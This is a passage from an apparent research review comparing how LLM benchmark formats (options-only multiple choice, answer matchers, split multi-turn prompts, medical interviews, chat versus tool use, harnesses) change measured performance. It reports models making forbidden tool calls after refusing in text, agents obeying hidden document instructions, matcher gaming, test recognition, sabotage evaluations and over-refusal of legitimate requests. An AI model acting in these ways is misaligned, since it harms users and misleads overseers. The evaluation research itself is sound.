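Raman and colleagues recommend letting the model reason before it sees the options. When models did this and then had to choose a letter immediately, multiple choice remained a good guide to their free-answer performance. But most reasoning models can't switch their reasoning off, so they start reasoning again when the options appear. The Qwen3 models can switch it off, and they gained more from reasoning with the options in view than any non-reasoning model did.

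Delaying the options has less effect on agents. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) tested agents that search a video for evidence before answering a question about it. When they hid the options until the final choice, every agent scored within 3.4 points of its ordinary multiple-choice result on every benchmark. The options had mainly helped the agents choose an answer and had done little to guide their search. Delaying the options ensures that an agent searches without hints from them, but the result is still a multiple-choice score.

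### Options without a question, and questions without a right option

When the question was hidden, the weakest reasoning model in Raman and colleagues' study outscored the best non-reasoning model. Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above chance. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80%.

When models saw only the answer options, reasoning models scored 12.6% higher than the others, but adding "none of the above" to the options cut that lead to 5.3%. The lead shrank partly because reasoning models chose "none of the above" 55.8% of the time, though it was correct only 25% of the time. Their written reasoning suggested that they were treating it as a trick question. Most chose it more selectively when they could see the question. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 was right 85% of the time when it chose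 "none of the above", but it chose it on only 58% of the questions where it was correct.

Newer models have the same weakness. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the correct option from 1,118 MMLU-Pro mathematics questions. They told the models to abstain if no option was valid and said that a wrong choice would lose a point. Each model still chose a wrong option on some of the questions it had answered correctly in every earlier run: 10.2% for GPT-5, 9.1% for Gemini 3.0 Flash and 19.4% for Claude Sonnet 5. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Without the explicit warning that there might be no valid option, Gemini's rate rose to about 31%. Some of the earlier successes may have depended on seeing the right answer in the list.

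### Why harder options don't reliably help

MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder to guess, with ten options per question where MMLU has four. To compare the two, Raman and colleagues rescaled the options-only accuracy $A$ so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1:

$$\frac{kA - 1}{k - 1}$$

On this scale, most models gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's, so the extra options helped somewhat. But most non-reasoning models still scored between 0.05 and 0.10, and two Mistral models gained more from the options on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. Reasoning models also gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than non-reasoning models did from MMLU's.

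Chandak and colleagues found a larger problem when they repeated their TruthfulQA test on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, training a small model on the answer options alone. The model scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, or 0.19 and 0.34 on the rescaled measure. Before this training, it scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro. The researchers suspect that the problem in MMLU-Pro comes from its additional options, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote, because a model can learn to tell machine-written wrong answers from right ones.

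Deleting the questions a model can guess from the answer options is another repair, but it protects only against models like the one that did the guessing. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options for 11,990 questions from a Ukrainian judges' exam, eight times each, and dropped the questions it got right five times or more. On the 8,128 that remained, Haiku scored 20.4%, below chance, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Most of the other models tested stayed near chance after a correction for their tendency to pick certain letters. The options in LEXam, another legal benchmark, did not reveal the answers, because they are phrases like "i and iii" that mean nothing without the question.

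Elimination may matter less for the strongest models than these results suggest. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, pooled the options from several questions on one topic into a single list and asked the model to match each question to its answer. This should hurt a model that relies on discarding a few weak options, because it now faces many more plausible ones, but not a model that recognises the right answer. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost one point and the much weaker Gemma 4 26B lost 21. The models answered with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the test doesn't show what they do when they can reason through the list. The right answer is also still in the list, so the test can't distinguish recognition from recall.

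The gaps in Raman and colleagues' study also depend on which questions they could use. They dropped those with phrases like "which of the following", which cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130. They then compared scores with and without options only where a program could grade the free answer, for example as a number or formula, so the result may not carry over to history or law. When there were no options, the program also marked correct answers wrong if it didn't recognise their form, which would make the gap look larger than it was.

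### Is it a fault to use the options?

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that answering correctly without seeing the question is not always a flaw. They tested 12 models on ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, showing the answer options with and without the question. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC from the options alone. Reasoning improved accuracy in most of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was shown, but in only 15 when it was hidden.

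They then read 180 pieces of written reasoning from three models on ARC. Some used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to infer the missing question. When a model guessed the question and then chose the right answer, its guess matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong answer. A student who inferred the question this way would be showing some knowledge of science.

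The written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its choice, though it passed several standard checks. Balepur and colleagues also can't rule out that the models had seen the questions in training. The same is true of *From Small to Large*, in which Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed models only the options of medical exam questions. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the hidden questions, which could be memory or inference. Still, *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, supports the distinction between clever inference and shallow cues. Models scored much higher on questions they could answer from the options alone, but slightly lower on questions the toolkit flagged as having real shortcuts.

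Even so, the score doesn't measure what a model can do unaided. A model may use real chemistry to eliminate three options and still be unable to produce the fourth for a user who hasn't listed it. Balepur and colleagues' finding matters more for repairing a benchmark, because it means that deleting every question a model can answer from the options alone would discard good questions along with bad ones. They suggest reading the model's reasoning and fixing the faulty option. In one question, three options were kitchen items and the correct one was a car engine. Replacing the engine with a gas stove removed the clue.

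### Matching free answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options but keeping the answer key. The model writes a free answer, and a second model, the matcher, decides whether it means the same as the correct option, which doesn't require solving the problem. On difficult MATH problems, Chandak and colleagues compared each grading method with a rule-based checker, using Scott's $\pi$, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and reaches 1 when two graders always agree. A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72 when judging answers without a reference, and multiple choice scored 0.26. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, recent matchers agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Matching didn't raise the total cost, because models wrote longer responses when given options.

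The main drawback of removing answer options is that many questions become unusable. "Which of these is a mammal?" has thousands of correct answers without the list. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with one specific answer, which eliminated more than half of them, and the questions that remained skewed towards science and mathematics.

Nananukul and Kejriwal skipped this filtering. Their 12 models averaged 82.3% on 2,576 medical questions with options and 50.9% without, but some of that drop probably comes from questions with several defensible answers. Calculations avoid this problem because a program can check a number. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compared chosen and computed answers to the same problems. Scores with options were still 12 to 27 points higher after correcting for guessing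 and removing faulty answer keys, even though computed answers within 20% of the key counted as correct. This is good evidence that the gap persists in 2026 models and isn't just due to poor grading.

Matchers also have faults. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) tested padding answers, hedging between several and adding contradictions. These tricks generally lowered scores, but one small matcher, Gemma-2-2B, was so lenient that it sometimes marked every answer in a set correct. The study used fixed prompts, and a developer training a model against a matcher could find better tricks. The choice of grader matters even without gaming. When Piercy and colleagues had two models rate the same free answers about videos, the average ratings differed by up to 14.7 points out of 100.

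Removing options can also make an old benchmark useful again. On the GPQA Diamond questions that Chandak and colleagues kept, removing options lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, and the best model scored 60%. Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that every model tested failed on the same 12.7% of GPQA Diamond questions when there were no options. However, answer format does not predict saturation across benchmarks, so removing options does not generally protect against it.

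The evidence on rankings is mixed. In Chandak and colleagues' comparison of 17 models, several open models fell in the rankings when the answer options were removed, while some small commercial chat models rose. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found the same order in both formats for six models on 150 news questions, although GPT-5's accuracy dropped by about 15%. A group of six has fewer closely scored pairs that could switch places, so this result is weak evidence that the order would hold on a leaderboard with many models.

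## The same tasks set as exams and as conversations

Even without answer options, a test question still presents the whole problem in one prompt, as in an exam. People who use chat models often begin with part of a request and supply the rest as they go. Most benchmarks don't test this, and those with several turns, such as MT-bench, have usually posed related subtasks that an evaluator can score separately. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) instead tested models in conversations where the user never states the whole task in one message.

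### Splitting a prompt into turns

Laban and colleagues took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into small pieces. In one problem from GSM8K, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will take to have 60. The split version opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and gives the snowball-making rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages.

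GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the pieces of the request, revealed at most one per turn, and reworded each to fit the conversation. The model under test got the background it needed, such as the layout of a database, but wasn't told that the request was incomplete. It could ask a question, hedge or attempt an answer. The harness scored every attempt and ended the conversation when one was correct or the pieces ran out. On tasks with a right answer, the model could therefore make several attempts in conversation but only one in the exam format.

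The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school word problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents. Fifteen models attempted every instruction ten times in each format, which produced more than 200,000 conversations.

As a check on the rewording, the researchers also put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. Scores then averaged 95.1% of those for the original prompts. When the pieces arrived over several turns, scores fell by an average of 39% relative to the original prompts, and every model did worse on every task. The table shows two of the tasks for the seven models with the best single-prompt averages:

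| Model | Tool calls, one prompt (%) | Tool calls, conversation (%) | Word problems, one prompt (%) | Word problems, conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 36.3 | 90.2 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.0 | 47.5 | 95.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4o | 96.1 | 65.0 | 93.8 | 67.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4 | 33.3 | 85.4 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7 | 62.9 | 91.7 | 70.7 |
| o3 | 89.8 | 60.2 | 81.6 | 63.1 |
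| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.4 | 42.6 | 90.6 | 66.1 |

Turning an old test into a conversation makes it harder, but doesn't always separate models more clearly. On tool calls, the seven models score within ten points of one another with one prompt. In conversation, their scores span 32 points and their order changes, with Gemini 2.5 Pro dropping from first to sixth. On the word problems, every score falls in conversation, but the spread shrinks from about 14 points to 8.

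### Lost ability and lost reliability

Laban and colleagues divided the fall into two parts. Let $S$ be a model's ten scores on one instruction, each from 0 to 100, and let $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ be their 90th and 10th percentiles. "Aptitude" $A$ is roughly the model's best performance, and "unreliability" $U$ is the gap between its best and its worst:

$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

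When tasks were set as a conversation instead of a single prompt, models' aptitude fell by 16% on average and their unreliability rose by 112%. In conversation, a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction were about 50 points apart.

This division depends partly on the metric. Four of the six tasks allow only right or wrong answers. If a model goes from solving such a task in all ten runs to solving it in six, its 90th percentile stays at 100 and its 10th falls from 100 to 0. The whole loss counts as unreliability, although the average score has dropped by 40 points. So the figures show that models can still finish most of these tasks in conversation some of the time, but a user who has the conversation only once may see it fail.

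Random sampling explains only part of the variation. Setting the temperature to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 on single prompts but left it at around 30 in conversation, even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0.

A better explanation is that models' own earlier replies mislead them. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1% in conversation. It averaged 76.6% when a final message restated every piece, and 90.9% when it got the same pieces in a single message with no conversation before it. The model had all the information in the last two cases, so the earlier turns seem to have lowered its score by about 14 points. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on the wrong answer. Scores for the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, fell about as much as the others. Their replies were 33%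 longer on average, which left more room for assumptions.

Real users seldom give facts one at a time, so the researchers also split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when the instruction was split into only two.

### Results from 2026

Later studies have found the same drop in performance. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) compared full and split prompts on the same six kinds of task, and all five models did worse in conversation. The drops were large for tool calls and database queries, and smallest for summaries. Models that scored higher on the full prompt did not reliably have smaller drops.

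*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar loss on questions that require a model to combine several facts. Letting the model retrieve documents improved its answers but didn't remove the gap. Retrieval also added a problem, because splitting a question changes which documents the search finds, even when the meaning stays the same. In some comparisons, a stronger model lost its entire advantage over a weaker one.

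The simulated users in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) changed their minds, for example by revising a detail or switching to another request. Models including GPT 5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 mostly scored lower than they did with a single prompt, by up to about 30% in relative terms. On SWE-bench, several agents used all 100 of their allowed tool calls.

The smaller fall, a maximum of 30% compared with an average of 39%, isn't evidence of progress, because the tasks and conversations were different. The gap has persisted into 2026, and these studies don't show whether it has narrowed.

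### Medical cases as interviews

The writer of a medical exam case has already done part of a doctor's work by picking out the relevant symptoms and test results. CRAFT-MD, which Johri and colleagues published in 2025, turns written cases into patient interviews. *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a test of whether a model can lead a clinical conversation, take a complete history and reach the right diagnosis.

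*A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* applied the method to neurosurgery board-exam questions. Diagnostic accuracy was lower in conversation than on the written cases. The study also had to adapt the interview for patients in different states of consciousness, since neurosurgical patients can't always describe their symptoms.

Both of these use simulated patients. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used threads of questions from real patients. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question in a thread and 59.0 on the third, while GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2, so GPT-5's lead shrank from 17.0 points to 8.8. This is weaker evidence about format than the split prompts provide, because a patient's third question is a different question from the first and may be harder.

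### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial, led from the University of Oxford, in which members of the public consulted LLMs about medical problems. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each up to two of ten everyday medical scenarios. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

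The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models, and checked the conversations to see what the models had told people:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario (%) | Named one while talking to a participant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 |

Participants using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The models alone chose the correct care in 56.3% of cases on average. Participants using them did so in less than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group's result.

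Both the users and the models contributed to these results. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the user began with only part of the necessary information; in seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

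The second loss came when participants decided which suggestions to believe. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than the models at separating good suggestions from bad ones. The scoring makes this loss look somewhat larger than it was, because a list counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, which favored longer lists.

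Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 related questions from MedQA, a conventional benchmark of medical licensing questions. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

The trial ran in late 2024 with models that are now old, and the participants were imagining illnesses they did not have. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether users would benefit.

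### What simulated users miss

Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. Their results also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care. The simulated results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult when choosing care, and did not predict which they would find difficult when naming conditions.

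The split-prompt experiments used simulation for another purpose, so this doesn't undermine them. Laban and colleagues were testing how a model copes when information arrives gradually, and a simulated user let them hold everything else fixed. They inspected several hundred conversations and found that simulation errors had hurt the model in fewer than 2%. They also say that the conversations don't represent how people talk to models. Their simulated user always supplies every necessary fact and rarely goes off the subject, so they think their results probably understate the losses in real use. The Oxford figures fit that view, although some real users also noticed a model's mistakes and corrected it, which a user who only supplies facts would not do.

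### Why Microsoft's system did well step by step

Microsoft's results look at first like a counterexample. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced SDBench, a benchmark built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model or doctor being tested starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. A second model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it specifically. A third model grades the diagnosis.

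In the 2025 preprint, 21 generalist physicians from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, worked through the 56 most recent cases without outside references and got 19.9% right. OpenAI's o3, with a plain prompt, got 78.6% on the full set of cases. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one model play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who tracks costs. Its standard version, running on o3, got 81.9% and cut the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 per case.

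The study appeared in *Science* in October 2026 with updated results, according to EconoTimes's *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the complex cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and online references and 22% for those who couldn't. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. *SDBench*, the benchmark's website by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes a second set of cases taken from de-identified hospital records.

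So a model can perform very well when it has to gather information over many turns, but SDBench makes this much easier than the Oxford trial did. The prompt tells the model from the start to ask questions and order tests. The gatekeeper answers in clinical language and never forgets a symptom. If the file lacks a requested result, the gatekeeper invents a plausible one, because in early trials the reply "Not Available" had suggested that the request was off track. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis. The model's diagnosis goes straight to the grader, so no patient has to understand it or decide whether to trust it.

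Both studies tested GPT-4o, and its results show how much the other party to the conversation matters. On Microsoft's cases, it scored 49.3% with a plain prompt, while the best of the 21 physicians scored 41%. In the Oxford trial, people who used it were worse than the control group at naming common conditions.

SDBench's headline comparison is between a system and physicians who both work step by step, so it also measures something different from the drop in scores between exam and conversation. The physicians were all generalists, who would normally refer many such cases to a specialist. Every patient in the journal cases was seriously ill, so the test can't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone healthy. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments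 with physicians'.

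## The same harmful requests in chat and with tools

To test a chat model's safety, an evaluator usually sends it a list of harmful requests and reports the share that it refuses. This method suits chat models better than the completion-era safety tests did, because a chat model can refuse. But an agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable, for example by opening a patient's record or sending money. An evaluator who has only a refusal rate from chat therefore still needs to know whether the model would also refuse to act.

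### Refusals that did not carry over

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, arranged in matched sets of three. The first prompt in each set makes a request in plain chat, the second makes the same request of a model that has tools, and the third adds pressure to comply. Half of the sets are harmful and half are benign. Each field has five tools, such as one that changes a student's grade, and each tool has a rule, written in code, that defines a forbidden use. A tool call might break a rule by requesting protected data or leaving out a required approval. The model either replies in text or writes a tool call, which is never executed.

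The main measure is conditioned divergence, the share of requests refused in chat that still led to an unsafe tool call. Let $R$ be the set of harmful requests that a model refused in chat, and let $u_m(t)$ be 1 if the model made an unsafe call on the matching prompt in tool mode $m$ (ordinary or pressured) and 0 if it didn't. Then

$$\Delta_m = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{t \in R} u_m(t)$$

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and ordinary prompting, it made an unsafe call on 150 of those 289, so its conditioned divergence is 51.9%. The last column below follows from the study's other figures:

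| Model | Refused in chat (%) | Conditioned divergence, ordinary prompt (%) | Conditioned divergence, pressured prompt (%) | Unsafe calls on requests it had not refused in chat, ordinary prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 51.9 | 65.7 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 28.7 | 34.7 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 24 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 14 |

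Every model made fewer unsafe tool calls on requests it had refused in chat, but the size of the drop varied. The rate of unsafe calls fell by about half for Llama, but only from 62% to 52% for Qwen. The two models refuse almost the same share of requests in chat, so a chat test would have rated them about equally safe.

Command R's low figure reflects how rarely it called tools, not good judgement. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool on only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Across the five models, 73% to 100% of the calls made on harmful requests were unsafe, so the differences in divergence mostly reflect how readily each model calls a tool.

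A model can give a harmful response without calling a tool. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models a tool that fetches a web page and harmful requests that pointed to a relevant page. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the requests, the lowest rate of the seven, but gave a harmful response to 67.2%, mostly by answering from memory. Judged only by its unsafe tool calls, it would have looked like the safest model.

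Gupta and colleagues' comparison also changes both the model's access to tools and the wording of the request. Their tool prompts name specific tools, while their chat prompts never mention any, and they acknowledge that their design can't separate the two effects. A model might refuse one wording and accept the other even in chat. All five models are also open and much less capable than the best models.

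### Changing one thing at a time

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, came closer to isolating the tools. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs each request with the tools needed to carry it out, and left the text of the requests unchanged. They then altered the surrounding instructions step by step, from plain chat to an explicit order to call the tool. The table gives the share of harmful requests that eight open models refused at three of the steps:

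| Model | Plain chat (%) | Tools visible, model told to answer in prose (%) | Model told to call the tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 88.9 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 85.7 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 64.2 | 45.4 |

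Telling a model it was an agent, without giving it tools, changed its refusal rate by at most about eight percentage points, usually upwards. Showing it the tools lowered the refusal rate in all eight models, even when they were instructed to answer in prose. This step accounted for 23% to 62% of the total fall in refusals, and more when the prompt kept its general advice to use tools.

The chat column also looks much like a saturated benchmark. Seven of the eight models refused at least 89% of the requests, so their chat scores barely distinguish them. When ordered to act, the same seven refused between 9.6% and 79.4%. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B differ by less than one point in chat but by 68 points with tools.

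Part of the fall may come from the difference in scoring, since a language model judged the chat replies while code checked for the relevant call in the tool conditions. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge this. They also switched off the models' reasoning where they could.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, kept the whole prompt the same in chat and with tools. They asked two older open models to make bank transfers under a rule that capped each transfer at $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger sum. Llama 3.1 70B never broke the rule in chat. With a transfer tool, it broke or tried to break the rule in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. In one example, a model refused a $2,000 transfer in chat but made two $1,000 transfers when it had the tool.

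These were ordinary requests that happened to conflict with a rule, so the study is weaker evidence about malicious ones. Refusing was also easier in chat, where the model couldn't have moved any money. According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly in chat, but in the results Mistral 7B gave advice that broke the rule in up to 18% of cases.

### Refusing in words while making the call

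In the experiments described so far, the refusal and the tool call come from separate runs, but both can occur in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six commercial and open models that were at or near the frontier in February 2026. Gupta and colleagues, who adapted the study's tools and scoring rules, describe it as comparing chat prompts with tool prompts, but every run had tools. Cartagena and Teixeira scored both the final text and the tool calls of each run, then counted how many of the runs that ended in a refusal also contained a forbidden call.

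How often a model made a forbidden call despite refusing in text depended heavily on the model and the system prompt. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). The rate was 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 34.3% and 53.2% for the other four models. With a prompt that stressed safety, the rates fell to between 1.0% for Claude and 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2.

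The 79.3% is less serious than it looks, because the prompt told the model to call the relevant tools before responding, and the researchers scored only the last message as text. A model could therefore look up the records and then refuse to share them. That differs from refusing a request and carrying it out anyway, though it still matters where the lookup itself breaches privacy.

Nawal and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for the refusal in the same turn as the call, before the model had received the page. Refusals accompanied 33.6% of the harmful calls. Their models were small (3 to 12 billion parameters), so the exact share may not apply to larger ones, but the result shows that the pattern doesn't depend on the model switching to a refusal after a lookup.

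Claude Sonnet 4.5's good results need the same caution as Command R's. Under a neutral prompt, it made no forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models, but it called no tools at all in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%.

### Judging an action and choosing it

Models with tools may take harmful actions even when they can recognize the harm. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three open models the same workplace scenarios in two forms. In one, the model judged whether to allow or block a proposed action. In the other, it chose its next action from several candidate tool calls. All three models sometimes judged that an action should be blocked but still preferred it when choosing what to do.

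The researchers then altered the models' internal activations. Pushing the activations along one direction reliably moved the judgement towards "block" but barely affected the choice of action. The effect on the action was only 1.0% to 3.6% of the effect of an equally large push along a direction derived from the action choice. When they put both steps in one text and fixed the verdict at "block", strengthening the judgement still had no reliable effect on the action that followed.

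Chen and colleagues used log-likelihood scoring to compare candidate tool calls instead of letting the models generate their own, so the highest-scoring call may not be the one the model would have written.

Other evidence supports the main point, though. Rodríguez and colleagues trained a simple classifier on activations from chat prompts, and it still separated harmful from benign prompts when the model had tools, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91, so the activations still carried some information about the harm. Gupta and colleagues found that the internal signal associated with refusing was weaker with tools in four of their five models. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly by stopping the model from calling a tool at all.

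### Where chat safety carries over

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that developers' safety training rewards refusals in text and only partly affects which tool calls a model makes. Nawal and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training their seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 benign requests paired with normal answers. The training included no tool calls. If the models' behavior in text and with tools were entirely separate, the training should not have changed how often they fetched pages for harmful requests.

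Refusal training in chat greatly reduced the rate of harmful tool calls in three models. The rate fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B, and all three still used the tool on at least 94.9% of benign requests. The results for the other four models are hard to interpret because two stopped using the tool even on benign requests, one used it less often on them, and one produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Each model was trained only once, so this is pilot evidence, but it counts against the idea that refusal training in chat has no effect on agents.

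Safety reminders in the system prompt can also narrow the gap. In Gupta and colleagues' study, replacing a neutral prompt with one that included such reminders cut conditioned divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma, from 37% to 11% for Llama, and from 63% to 39% for Qwen. A developer can't assume that a safety score from one system prompt will hold under another, even if the model and its tools stay the same.

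### Evidence from frontier models

There is less matched evidence on frontier models, and it points to a smaller gap. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* compared 1,040 pairs of prompts and reports that recasting harmful requests as tool operations lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate from 80.7% to 69.9%, the smallest drop among the three models it tested.

For newer models, developers' safety reports give separate results for chat and for agents. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 roughly comparable to Sonnet 4.6 in its conversational tests, though Sonnet 5 raised concerns somewhat earlier. As a coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones. The two sets of tests use different requests, so they can't show how often a refusal in chat carries over to agent use. Still, anyone who read only the chat results would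 have missed a large change in the model's behavior as an agent.

Agents can also do harm while carrying out a legitimate request, and a refusal test can't detect this because the model has no reason to refuse. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work in simulated email, chat, calendar and document services. Unsafe actions included sending confidential data to outsiders, deleting protected emails and obeying instructions hidden in a document. When given full instructions for using the services, agents built on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of the safety trials. The study had no chat version for comparison, and many of its tasks couldn't have one.

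### Recognising a test by its format

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a harness on Petri, an open-source testing framework, to imitate a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility of a test much less often in this harness than in Petri itself. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used AISI's methods to check whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed cases. When asked, the models could not reliably tell the harness's transcripts from records of real use. These results concern agents, so they don't show how much recognising a test inflates refusal rates in chat. Models can also mistake real use for a test. When Anthropic investigated several cybersecurity tests that had reached real systems, it found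 that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

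## The same model run in different harnesses

In AISI's tests, the same models were less likely to suspect they were being evaluated in one harness than in another. The harness can also change the share of tasks an agent completes, sometimes by 20 percentage points or more. Leaderboards and launch announcements often credit the whole score to the model.

### How a harness affects the score

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines a harness as three procedures, $h = (C_h, U_h, T_h)$. $C_h$ builds the context, $U_h$ carries out actions and records what happened, and $T_h$ decides when to stop. At each step $t$, the harness turns the state $s_t$, which includes the history, the files and the remaining budget, into the text the model receives, $c_t = C_h(s_t)$. The model's only contribution is to reply with an action, $a_t \sim \pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$, where $\pi_m$ is its distribution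 over possible replies. $U_h$ then carries out the action, collects the result and updates the state to $s_{t+1}$. The cycle repeats until $T_h$ ends the run.

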